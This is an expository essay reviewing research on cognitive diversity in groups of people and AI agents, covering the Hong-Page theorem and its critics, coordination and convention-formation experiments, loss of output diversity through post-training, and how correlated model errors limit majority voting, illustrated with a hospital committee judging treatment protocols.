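The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that the theorem is false as stated. It can fail when two solutions have the same value, because an agent can move from one to the other without making progress. In her example with four solutions and three agents, no group does better than the best agent alone. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but she argues that it then does little more than restate its assumptions. Under those assumptions, the whole pool together always succeeds and the best agent alone sometimes fails, so the pool beats any number of copies of the best agent.

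Her illustration uses a die with one agent for each face. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six agents. Among 10,000 throws, the fifty best results will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best agent. The theorem compares these two groups. An employer with six applicants couldn't hire either group, because both include the same agent more than once.

Thompson also shows that the simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because every agent gets stuck at the second-best solution if it lies further from the best than any agent can step. She reran the simulation with groups of ten that had the maximum score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups, and she concluded that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness.

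Duijf thinks Kuehn (2017) and Singer (2019) have answered the point about randomness. Hong and Page's measure compares two lists of steps position by position, so it treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although they contain the same steps. Singer proposed measuring how much of the range of heuristics a group's members cover together. A group with the maximum score on the original measure can cover less of that range than a random group. With steps of up to 20 places, ten agents can score the maximum while using only ten different step lengths, whereas ten random agents use about sixteen on average.

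Other objections still stand. Duijf cites work by Holman, Grim and their colleagues showing that, unlike real experts, the best agents in the model don't succeed repeatedly. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* keeps the same framework but allows members to disagree about where to go. It proves the opposite conclusion, that a group that gives up much of its diversity to keep its ability beats one that gives up a little ability to keep full diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

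The critics' objections do not undermine the observation that a second searcher helps only where the first is stuck and the second is not. An organiser can use this without the theorem, by asking where each member tends to get stuck. How much this matters depends on the problem. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on networks of people and machines, distinguishes smooth problems, where every improvement leads towards the same best answer, from rugged ones, which have many solutions that no small change improves but that are not the best. Raising a dose until the side effects outweigh the benefit is a smooth problem, and one careful member can solve it. Choosing drugs, timings and discharge rules that work together is probably a rugged problem, and on those a group does better if it keeps considering several solutions for longer.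 Hemmatian and colleagues add that, past a certain point, more diversity creates friction without adding solutions.

### Does the argument carry over to AI agents?

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that breakthroughs are more likely to come from varied groups of AI agents than from one superintelligent system. Varied groups search more widely and are slower to settle on a misleading answer. For decades most researchers blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and the correct explanation, a bacterial infection, survived only because a few dissenters kept working on it. In a varied group, cautious members can also focus on accuracy while others make bold guesses, which is hard for a single researcher to combine. They think these benefits don't depend on anything specifically human, and that AI agents avoid the personal tensions that make disagreement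 difficult for people.

Thompson's complaint about clones is much weaker for AI agents, because developers can copy them. If a hospital tests thirty products and buys the three top scorers, all three may run on the same model, which comes close to her fifty copies of the best agent. The copies aren't perfectly redundant, since a language model generates its words partly at random and may answer differently each time.

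The premise that somebody can always move on is harder to satisfy. Singer and Garzino Demo accept that telling one model to play devil's advocate is not enough, because the critic shares the gaps in the original model's training data. They describe three ways to make agents differ: more random output, different instructions or personas, and different training data or architectures. They expect the last to make the agents' errors least alike.

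*Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much instructions can make agents differ. Xu and colleagues told five agents to answer a survey of values as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand would, and scored how far apart the answers were on a scale of 0 to 100. The most common real answers in those countries scored 44. When one model played all five roles, the best of 18 models scored 36, and GPT-5.4, a more recent one, scored 25. Among all the possible assignments of models to roles, almost 1.9 million, the most varied mixture scored less than two points above the best single model. The agents' answers became more alike when they could see one another's. The survey concerns values, so it is only indirect evidence about beliefs, but it suggests that a hospital can't count on getting a cautious pharmacist and a bold surgeon by asking one model to play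 both.

Singer and Garzino Demo want AI communities to pursue "varied and partly conflicting objectives", whereas the agents in Hong and Page's theorem all share the same goal. Conflicting objectives may be useful across a whole field, where many teams work separately and others later pick out what succeeded. A single committee with conflicting objectives also needs a common standard for judging proposals. The hospital could ask one agent to look only for harms and another only for benefits, provided that all seven members judge the resulting proposals by the same measure of harm to patients.

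Hong and Page's agents also know at once whether a new solution is better. The committee may wait a year to find out whether a new discharge rule has reduced complications, and until then it can only estimate. Varied proposals are then of little use unless the committee can judge them well, which requires sources that are more accurate than chance.

### A search shared by people and AI agents

Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, tested a search in which players did get immediate scores. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass" or "harbor", and after each guess saw a score for how close it was in meaning. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round began with the best guess from earlier in the game. This resembles Hong and Page's relay, with everyone trying to raise the same score. The study ran 200 games in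 each of four conditions: a different person played each round, one person played all ten, Gemini 2.5 Flash played all ten, or people and Gemini each played about half. The 503 human players were not told that AI might have made some of the guesses.

The mixed groups did best. Their best guess per round scored 87.8 on average on an arbitrary scale, against 65.3 for the AI-only groups. The human groups scored in between but had caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds. The AI-only groups tended to stay near the guess they received, whether it was good or bad, and in one game with the target word "compass" they kept returning to musical instruments. Only 37% of their guesses in a game were different words, compared with 58% in the mixed groups. People changed direction more often when the guess they received had a poor score. In the mixed groups, the AI agents did much better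 than they did among themselves, while people did about as well as in human groups. Li and colleagues conclude that people's wider-ranging guesses moved the AI agents out of unpromising areas.

As a control, Li and colleagues tested whether two different models would do as well as people and a model. Groups that mixed Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.1 scored 72.8, better than either model alone (65.3 and 64.1). The gain was about a third of that from mixing people with Gemini, and the two-model groups used no more distinct words than Gemini alone. Raising the randomness of the model's output did not improve scores, which counts against the first of Singer and Garzino Demo's three ways of making agents differ. Google and OpenAI released these models in 2025, and newer ones may search differently. Li and colleagues note that guessing single words is much simpler than writing or scientific discovery,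 and that players passed on only their best guess.

### Coordinating actions

Some coordination requires everyone to do the same thing. For example, every ward should use the same dosing chart, and a nurse who prefers another chart does harm by using it. But Hemmatian and colleagues' definition of coordination also covers complementary choices, where the group fails if everyone makes the same choice.

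Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied a case of this sort. In their experiment, 50 AI agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, chose each day between two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and up to 100 when everyone uses it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. The agents remembered their own last five trips and received a daily message. When the message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, they split fairly evenly and averaged 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a one-sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch, so the road might become crowded. About 96% of the agents then took the same road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut their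 trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Almost none did, even after 100 days.

The agents had the same information and reasoned about it in much the same way. Each expected the others to switch, so hardly any did. People given the same tip and warning split more evenly. In six rooms of 20 people each, the average trip was 62 minutes, about the same as if everyone had tossed a coin. People followed the tip 51% of the time on average, but some followed it almost always and others almost never, and most kept to their habits. Of 100 comparable agents, 98 followed it less than 10% of the time. Ezaki and colleagues think this variety of habits may have kept people's choices balanced, though the experiment does not isolate its effect.

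In 24 more rooms, people and agents shared the 20 seats, and everyone received the tip and the warning. The table shows average travel times in minutes, with the all-human and all-agent groups for comparison.

| AI agents among the 20 | Whole room | People | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62 | 62 | none |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 62 | 57 | 67 |
| 15 | 71 | 44 | 80 |
| 20 | 96 | none | 96 |

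People learned to take the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents in the room, they followed the tip 91% of the time and had much shorter trips than the agents. Their adjustment kept the room's average trip far shorter than in the all-agent groups, but the delays were shared unequally. If the agents had been travelling on behalf of clients, those clients would have been delayed while the others travelled quickly.

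The mixed rooms provide weaker evidence of a causal effect than these differences suggest. Crowding rose with the number of agents in all eight blocks of rooms, which gives p = 0.004 if the blocks are independent. But some blocks shared recruitment periods, and treating those as single units raises the p-value to 0.06 or 0.25, the lowest possible with so few units. The number of agents in a room was also related to the order of recruitment, and the team completed some rooms under amended rules after seeing early results. The all-human and all-agent groups ran at other times and with different incentives. Every agent was also instructed to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged it to second-guess the others.

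The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning also added time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only about 3 minutes and 5 minutes, respectively. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing cut its average under the warning from 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents using GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combined different models.

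They did give agents different messages. In groups of 20 agents, the average was 71 minutes when everyone saw the previous day's travel times and 95 when everyone saw the tip and warning. When only five agents received the tip and warning, the average fell to 65. Members of a group can therefore cooperate better by acting differently, even if they have the same beliefs. The hospital's three booking agents could share all their information and still avoid a queue if the hospital assigned each agent a different scanner.

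### When members differ in values

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, varied the agents' values. They built communities of 4, 10 or 30 agents, all running on the same Llama model, and gave many of the agents values such as security, achievement or benevolence by having them work through ethical dilemmas. The agents talked freely for 25 rounds, and then each proposed two rules for the community. Communities with a balanced mix of values scored highest on a combined measure that included depth of discussion and quality of rules, followed by those with uniform values and then those with no assigned values. Going from uniform to moderately mixed values helped more than going from moderately to fully mixed.

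According to the abstract, extreme diversity causes instability, and Hemmatian and colleagues cite the study for that claim. But in the reported results, the gains from diversity level off and do not reverse. The results also provide little evidence about accuracy, because a rule for a simulated community has no correct answer to check it against. Which values the members hold may matter as much as how many. In *Human Values Matter* (2026), another simulation of agent communities, strengthening some values made a community more stable, while strengthening others, including tradition, made it less stable. For a committee that already agrees on what counts as harm to patients, these studies are a weak reason to recruit members who disagree about it.

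The table applies to groups with a shared goal. Coordination takes up two rows because matching choices and complementary choices need opposite treatment.

| Type of decision | What to share | What to keep different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimating a number or reaching a verdict | The question and the definitions | Sources and methods, if each is better than chance |
| Searching for a better solution | One way of scoring proposals, and a common description of the problem | Ways of searching, and the points where members get stuck |
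| Coordinating on the same action | The plan | Nothing, once the group has settled the plan |
| Coordinating on complementary actions | The aim, and information about the shared resource | Roles, time slots or messages |

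## Agreeing on goals and terms while leaving the answer open

The hospital committee needs a shared question and shared definitions before it can judge a protocol, but it can easily word them in a way that settles the verdict in advance. *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026), a paper on how people and AI work together, separates three things that collaborators can agree on: a context in which they understand each other, a direction that moves the work towards completion, and a path. Collaboration cannot begin without a shared context and stalls without a shared direction, while agreement or disagreement about the path only changes how the work proceeds. The committee should therefore agree on its terms and goal, and let members reach a verdict in their own ways.

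### Writing the goal

Suppose the chair drafts the goal as "shorten hospital stays safely". This already includes a method, shortening stays, so a member who thinks some patients should stay longer has to argue against the goal as well as the protocol. "Help the hospital adopt modern protocols" is worse, because it assumes the protocol should be adopted. The doctors might discount that wording, but an AI agent given it as an instruction may well look for reasons to accept the protocol.

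The committee's existing goal, that as few patients as possible are harmed, specifies an outcome and leaves the method open, but it doesn't set how sure members must be before they accept a protocol. They could accept a protocol that is worse than the present treatment or reject one that is better. Members who weigh these two mistakes differently can agree that a protocol has a 65% chance of being better and still vote on opposite sides.

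The committee can use facts about the hospital to work out how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose 200 patients a year would follow the protocol, and its complication rate is either four percentage points higher or four lower than the current protocol's. Either mistake then causes 8 avoidable complications a year. But an accepted protocol stays in force for three years before the hospital reviews it, whereas its sponsors can resubmit a rejected one after a year. A wrong acceptance therefore causes 24 avoidable complications, and a wrong rejection causes 8. If *p* is a member's probability that the protocol is better, accepting is the better choice when 8*p* > 24(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 24/(24 + 8) = 75%.

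The goal could then read: "Choose the treatment that will leave fewer patients with complications. Count a wrong acceptance as three times as bad as a wrong rejection." An agent that gives the protocol an 80% chance of being better will vote for it, and a doctor who gives it 60% will vote against. Since both apply the same 75% threshold, they can only be disagreeing because their beliefs differ, and the others can ask each of them for evidence.

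The three-to-one cost ratio favours the present treatment. A member who wants a particular protocol rejected could argue for ten to one, which would raise the threshold to 91%. The committee can guard against this by setting the ratio before it knows which protocol comes next.

### Why shared concepts come first

A goal about complications guides the vote only if members count the same things as complications. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need concept alignment, meaning that they understand the world through the same concepts, before anyone can try to give them the same values. One of its examples is a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and this child may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree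 about what a fair share is.

Using the same word is weak evidence of having the same concept. Rane and colleagues cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The pointing would fit whether the word meant a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or the attached parts of a rabbit. They also cite an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background. It would have agreed with people about wolves in snow but not about wolves on grass.

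Rane and colleagues propose that talking with an AI system should work as well as talking with another person. This doesn't require identical concepts, since two people can talk about apples even if one pictures a red apple and the other a green one. They also accept that unusual behaviour from an AI can be valuable in a search for new ideas, as when the Go program AlphaGo won a game with a move that its opponent thought no human would have made. This leaves room for a group whose members share enough concepts to understand each other's objections but differ enough to raise them. However, the paper offers an argument with examples and gives no measure of how much sharing is enough.

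### Repairing a definition

Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) offer a practical answer to that question in *Alignment Games*. Their main example is a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person wants bold shapes and very little text, but the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. If the person replies that the result is too childish, the AI has to guess whether to change the colours, the pictures or the lettering, and it may spoil something that was already right.

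A frame is a person's working interpretation of a term for one task. It covers which features are relevant, what values they should take, how they depend on each other, what is not allowed, what to aim for and how much each consideration matters. It also includes the broader idea behind these choices, such as a birthday party or a children's museum. Two collaborators can differ in any of these, and the right way to resolve a difference depends on which one it is.

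An alignment game is an exchange over several turns in which collaborators find and repair such a difference. It starts with evidence that their frames differ, such as an odd result. One collaborator makes a move to diagnose or repair the difference, and the other accepts it, rejects it, adopts part of it or proposes something else. Both revise their frames and check whether the difference still matters. A move can add a fact or an example, change the frame directly, or prompt the other to reason differently, for instance by imagining a child who sees the poster from across a hallway. Subramonyam and colleagues advise gathering information first when the collaborators know only that something is wrong.

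Suppose the committee has records of 200 patients who followed a new protocol in a pilot. From the same files, an agent reports a complication rate of 6% and a doctor reports 10%. The doctor asks whether the agent counted a particular patient who fell on the ward two days after her operation, since the agent would not know what to change if told only that its figure was too low. It did not count her, because it counts only the events that published trials list, and those lists don't include falls. From there they find that the doctor counted eight patients the agent left out, five who fell on the ward and three who came back to the emergency department after going home.

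The doctor proposes redefining a complication as any unplanned event that needs treatment within thirty days of the operation, wherever it happens. The agent applies this definition and counts 21 patients, one more than she did, because it includes a man who came in with a dog bite on day twenty. She had left him out without noticing that she was making an exception. They could add "caused by the treatment" to the definition, but committee members who favour early discharge and those who oppose it will disagree about what caused a fall at home, and that is part of what the committee has to decide. They leave cause out and accept that the count will include some unrelated events, such as dog bites, which should be about as common under either treatment.

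To check the new definition, the doctor and the agent separately mark the complications in 100 older records. They differ on one, a patient who took a single tablet for nausea. Under the new definition, the complication rate is 10.5% in the pilot and 15% with the present treatment. A disagreement of about one point would not change which is lower, so they stop refining the definition. They still disagree about what the pilot shows. The agent groups patients by type of operation and expects the result to hold across the hospital, while the doctor groups them by frailty and suspects that the pilot took the fitter patients. They could count the same events without settling this, and the committee needs to hear both views.

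Subramonyam and colleagues call this stopping point task-sufficient alignment. Collaborators can have very different background associations and still make compatible judgements, while a small difference over a safety requirement can change the decision. Further repair takes effort and can disturb parts of the frame that already work. Subramonyam and colleagues also want designers to preserve useful differences, because an unexpected framing can reveal something neither side would have found alone. The committee could do this by letting one agent keep a second count under a wider definition, so that everyone can still see how many patients the official definition leaves out.

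The proposal has not yet been tested with users. Subramonyam and colleagues illustrate it by reinterpreting problems that people reported with three earlier systems, and they don't claim to know that a difference in frames caused those problems. They also warn that an AI's stated frame is a working description and may not match how the model processes a case. The committee should therefore check an agent's definition against patient records, as the doctor did, rather than rely on the agent to state it.

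### When shared terms form without anyone choosing them

Members who work together for long enough also develop shared terms without discussing them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied who shapes those terms when some members are AI agents. Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. Both partners wrote one English sentence describing it, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more for higher scores, and the agents were instructed to maximize the score too.

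The people came from universities in China and knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can process images. Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between all the members' sentences in the last round, where 1 means that all the sentences had the same meaning.

| AI agents | People | AI share | Agreement | Change from the all-human group |
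| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24 | 0% | 0.695 | |
| 3 | 21 | 12.5% | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 8 | 16 | 33.3% | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 | 12 | 50% | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 18 | 6 | 75% | 0.725 | +4.3% |

The groups with the fewest and the most agents agreed about equally well, but on different descriptions. When there were three agents, they seemed to move towards the people's way of describing the figure, although three are too few to be sure. When agents made up at least a third of the group, people moved towards the agents significantly more than the agents moved towards them. In the middle groups, neither side adapted fully to the other. When agents made up 75% of the group, they had introduced all the clusters of meaning that lasted to the end of the game.

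The group with three agents tended to compare the figure with something in the real world, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen used words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Language models rated how far the final descriptions made such real-world comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.802 for the group with three agents and 0.050 for the group with eighteen. The larger group also scored lower on describing the figure as a whole rather than listing its parts (0.353, against 0.685) and on describing an action (0.000, against 0.385). Two other models used as raters found the same pattern.

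Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the agents' influence. The agents' first sentences, written before any interaction, were much more alike than the people's, and the agents changed less as the game went on. Early in the game, people adopted more of their partners' wording than agents did, so the group drifted towards the agents' starting point.

They tested this by changing the agents' instructions in groups with eight agents. Agents told to keep their own wording reduced agreement by a further 9.6%, but more than doubled a measure of how far their influence went beyond wording into meaning (from 0.599 to 1.304). Agents told to imitate their partners left agreement about the same and scored lower on this measure (0.342). Chen and colleagues then replaced the model with a much smaller one, which could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round. Agreement rose from 0.534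 to 0.725, and influence on meaning fell to 0.462. A more capable agent can therefore make it harder for a group to settle on common terms, if it can keep using wording that people don't share.

People seem to have gone along with the agents without being persuaded. They reported less agreement with their group's final description when the group had eighteen agents than when it had three. In a questionnaire afterwards, they were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, except in the group with eighteen agents, which had only six people and showed the opposite preference.

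Judging by the numbers of people, Chen and colleagues ran one group at each AI share. Another group with eight agents might have settled on "rabbit" early and agreed well, and comparisons within one group cannot show how likely that is. The exact shares at which the pattern changes are therefore uncertain, and may differ for other models. The hospital committee has three agents among its seven members, an AI share of 43%, but the table is not a reliable basis for predicting its behaviour.

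The task also had no correct answer. Players earned money for matching each other, and "a sitting rabbit" is no truer of a tangram than "a triangle above a square". The experiment therefore shows that agents can change a group's conceptual framework, but not that they make the group less accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that a moderate share of agents could help a brainstorming group avoid settling too soon. This may be true, but members who fail to find common words are not necessarily exploring different ideas. On the committee, a similar drift could lead everyone to describe patients by the categories in the agents' trial reports and stop mentioning that a patient seemed confused or had nobody at home.

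### The same kind of game with right answers

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used tangrams in a game with right answers. One partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out of a grid. Partners swapped roles each turn for 50 turns, so each of ten figures came up five times. The AI was GPT-5 set to low reasoning effort, and people did not know whether their partner was human.

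| Pair | Correct at first | Correct by the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

Describing shapes by their geometry does not prevent accuracy, since pairs of GPT-5 copies relied on it heavily and did best. Of their descriptions, 38% were geometric, 57% mixed geometry with analogy, and only 5% were mainly analogies ("the ice skater"), compared with 68% for pairs of people. The GPT-5 pairs also kept writing more than 50 words a turn, while pairs of people got down to about six. Problems arose when people worked with GPT-5. People often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt, and when GPT-5 described figures to a person, it was no more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed.

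Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions over time. Its messages became as short as people's, and accuracy improved, but mixed pairs still did clearly worse than pairs of people. They conclude that partners need a shared way of interpreting what they see before they can build common terms. An agent that has picked up the doctors' phrases may therefore still apply them to different patients than the doctors would. Newer models may do better, but the committee will have to check cases to find out.

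### How alignment training affects an agent's concepts

Chen's agents began close together partly because they were copies of one model. Much research has asked whether training also narrows the range of answers a single model gives. In an early study, *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested five pairs of small open models. One version in each pair had been through alignment training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or other AI systems prefer. The models played many different people and chose colours to go with words, or judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third.

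No model matched the variety among people on colours, and only a few did on similarity. The aligned models mostly showed no more variety than their unaligned versions. Murthy and colleagues cite a study by Marti and colleagues in which two randomly chosen people were as likely to disagree as to agree about a given concept. The ten models had seven billion parameters each and are long out of date.

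Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) later traced the loss through successive stages of training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a version after each stage. They took 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two fully trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the variety of the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, kept 93%.

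The training examples seemed to matter as well as the method. The version trained first on answers from only two other models lost 62% of its variety at that stage, while the version that then trained on a broader mix lost 38%. Variety in wording held steady or grew while variety in meaning fell, so an agent that phrases its opinion differently each time may be giving the same opinion. Some of the loss is welcome, because training also removes wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

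Researchers disagree about whether training creates this narrowness or exposes it. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, with ten answers to each. The base model's answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the trained model's into 3.58, a difference the paper attributes to alignment. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) think that the base model already has the preferences. They trained one on general examples plus a few dozen metaphors, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors, although none of its training examples did. When they repeated an implausible metaphor five to seven times, the model learned it. The two findings are compatible if a base model favours one answer among many and later training makes it give that answer more often.

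Asking one model to play several people does not restore the variety in metaphors, just as it did not restore the variety in values in Xu and colleagues' survey. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that metaphors from simulated people were less varied than those from every group of real people, and approached human variety only when they became less fluent. Using models from several companies may not help much either, since *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that pairs of different models agreed more than pairs of people did in 12 of 13 languages.

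For a committee that wants shared terms, it matters more whether an agent can use a framework other than its own when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of a disagreement over values, such as putting personal choice ahead of the group. At first the models could answer from either side on request. With more training, they became worse at answering from the opposing side even when explicitly instructed to, including on topics the training had not covered. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the opposing view. Training the models only to recognise both views restored much of the lost ability and left their default preferences mostly unchanged.

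They deliberately trained on one-sided examples and don't claim that commercial models behave this way, but the committee can use a test based on their method. Before relying on an agent to apply the doctors' definition of a complication, the chair can describe two patients to it and ask which one the definition covers. If the agent chooses wrongly, it has not understood the definition, and a firmer instruction may not help. If it chooses correctly but then counts by its own definition, the chair should check the agent's instructions first.

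## Choosing the members and the voting rule

Even with an agreed definition of a complication, an organiser still has to decide who should judge the protocols and how many judges must approve one before the hospital adopts it. The organiser also has to count how often members err on the same cases, because accuracy figures do not show this, as the audit of a clinician and a model found.

### Counting shared mistakes

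Suppose the hospital knows how 100 past protocols turned out and wants a panel of three to screen new ones by majority vote. It has already chosen a doctor who misjudged 20 of the 100 and an agent that misjudged 15, including 3 that the doctor also misjudged. Two more agents, B and C, are candidates for the third seat.

| Candidate | Own mistakes | Shared with the doctor | Shared with the first agent | Shared with both | Mistakes by the panel |
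| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 12 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| C | 18 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

A majority of three is wrong whenever at least two members are. The number of protocols it misjudges is the sum of the mistakes each pair shares, minus twice the number all three share, because the sum counts those three times. With B, the majority misjudges 3 + 10 + 3 − 4 = 12 protocols, as many as B does alone. With C, it misjudges 3 + 4 + 3 − 2 = 8. C alone misjudges 50% more protocols than B, but B mostly repeats the first agent's mistakes, and when both are wrong they outvote the doctor.

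The count depends on knowing the right answers, and the hospital needs to get these from what happened to the patients rather than from a strong AI system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of an AI judge on multiple-choice questions. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. A hospital that chose agents this way would favour those that share the judge's mistakes.

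It should also use protocols whose results the agents cannot already have read. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for the probabilities of events on a prediction market, a site where people bet on outcomes. Models whose training data covered part of the period the questions came from were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions settled before that data ended than on later ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of the 15 on the original 208 questions but ninth on a set of 94 settled after every model's training.

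### The limit on a majority vote

Counting mistakes works for three members and a fixed set of cases. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a model that covers any number. Each member forms a hidden score for a proposal, and the score has a part that all members share and a part that is the member's own:

score of member *i* = √*ρ* × *W* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *εᵢ*

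Here *W* is the shared part, such as the effect of a misleading trial report that everyone has read, and *εᵢ* is the private part, such as one member's slip in reading a table. Both are random draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The parameter *ρ* (rho), which runs from 0 to 1, is both the share of the score's variance that comes from the shared part and the correlation between any two members' scores.

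Suppose each member is right with probability *p*. For a good proposal, a member votes correctly when the score falls below the cut-off Φ⁻¹(*p*). Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. When *p* is 0.8, the cut-off is about 0.84, because 80% of draws fall below 0.84. The same rule applies in reverse to bad proposals.

In a very large committee, about half the members have a private part above zero and half below, so the private parts cannot move the majority. Only *W* can, and the majority is wrong when √*ρ* × *W* exceeds the cut-off. The probability of that is

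error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

If members are right 80% of the time and the correlation *ρ* is 0.6, the square root of *ρ* is 0.775. Dividing 0.842, the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution, by 0.775 gives 1.087. A standard normal draw falls below −1.087 about 13.9% of the time, and adding members cannot bring the majority's error rate below that. The table lists the error rates for other correlations and for a committee of seven.

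| Correlation *ρ* | One member | Majority of seven | Majority of an unlimited number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A committee of seven whose members have a correlation of 0.6 would gain at most 1.5 percentage points in accuracy by adding more members. It would gain five points by replacing its members with equally accurate ones that have a correlation of 0.3.

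Here *ρ* is the correlation between the members' hidden scores, so it is higher than the correlation between their recorded mistakes. For two members who are each wrong on 20 cases in 100, a *ρ* of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37. An organiser can estimate *ρ* roughly by counting the cases that both members got wrong. In 100 cases, the expected count is 4 if their errors are unrelated, about 7 if *ρ* is 0.3 and about 10 if it is 0.6. Chance will often shift this count by two or three, so 100 past protocols can usually separate unrelated members from strongly correlated ones, but not from moderately correlated ones.

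### How alike AI agents' mistakes are

Li and Hai measured these correlations on 1,557 approve-or-reject items with known answers. The items covered four kinds of task: judging whether evidence supports a claim, whether a worked mathematical solution is correct, whether a program works, and whether an answer is true or a common misconception. Twenty open-weight models and eight commercial ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged each item four times, producing 174,384 votes.

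Votes by open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. If each member is right 80% of the time, a majority vote with unlimited members would be wrong about 4% of the time at a correlation of 0.24, near the bottom of the range across pairs, and about 18% of the time at 0.85, near the top. Repeated votes by one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average.

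Copies of a model can make a group's decisions worse, because each copy has a vote. Suppose the hospital's three agents all run on one model and always vote together, that the model and each of the four doctors are right 80% of the time, and that their errors are otherwise unrelated. A majority of the seven is then wrong if the model and at least one doctor are wrong, or if the model is right and all four doctors are wrong. The probability of this is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁴) + 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or 11.9%. If the three copies shared one vote, a majority of the five votes would be wrong only 5.8% of the time.

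The same thing happens when agents estimate quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 small and medium-sized open models on 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. Independent answers with no bias on any question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of just one of them, but no mixture beat the single most accurate model.

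Choosing models from different companies is a weak safeguard against shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more than others, but so did accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies have announced no connection between them.

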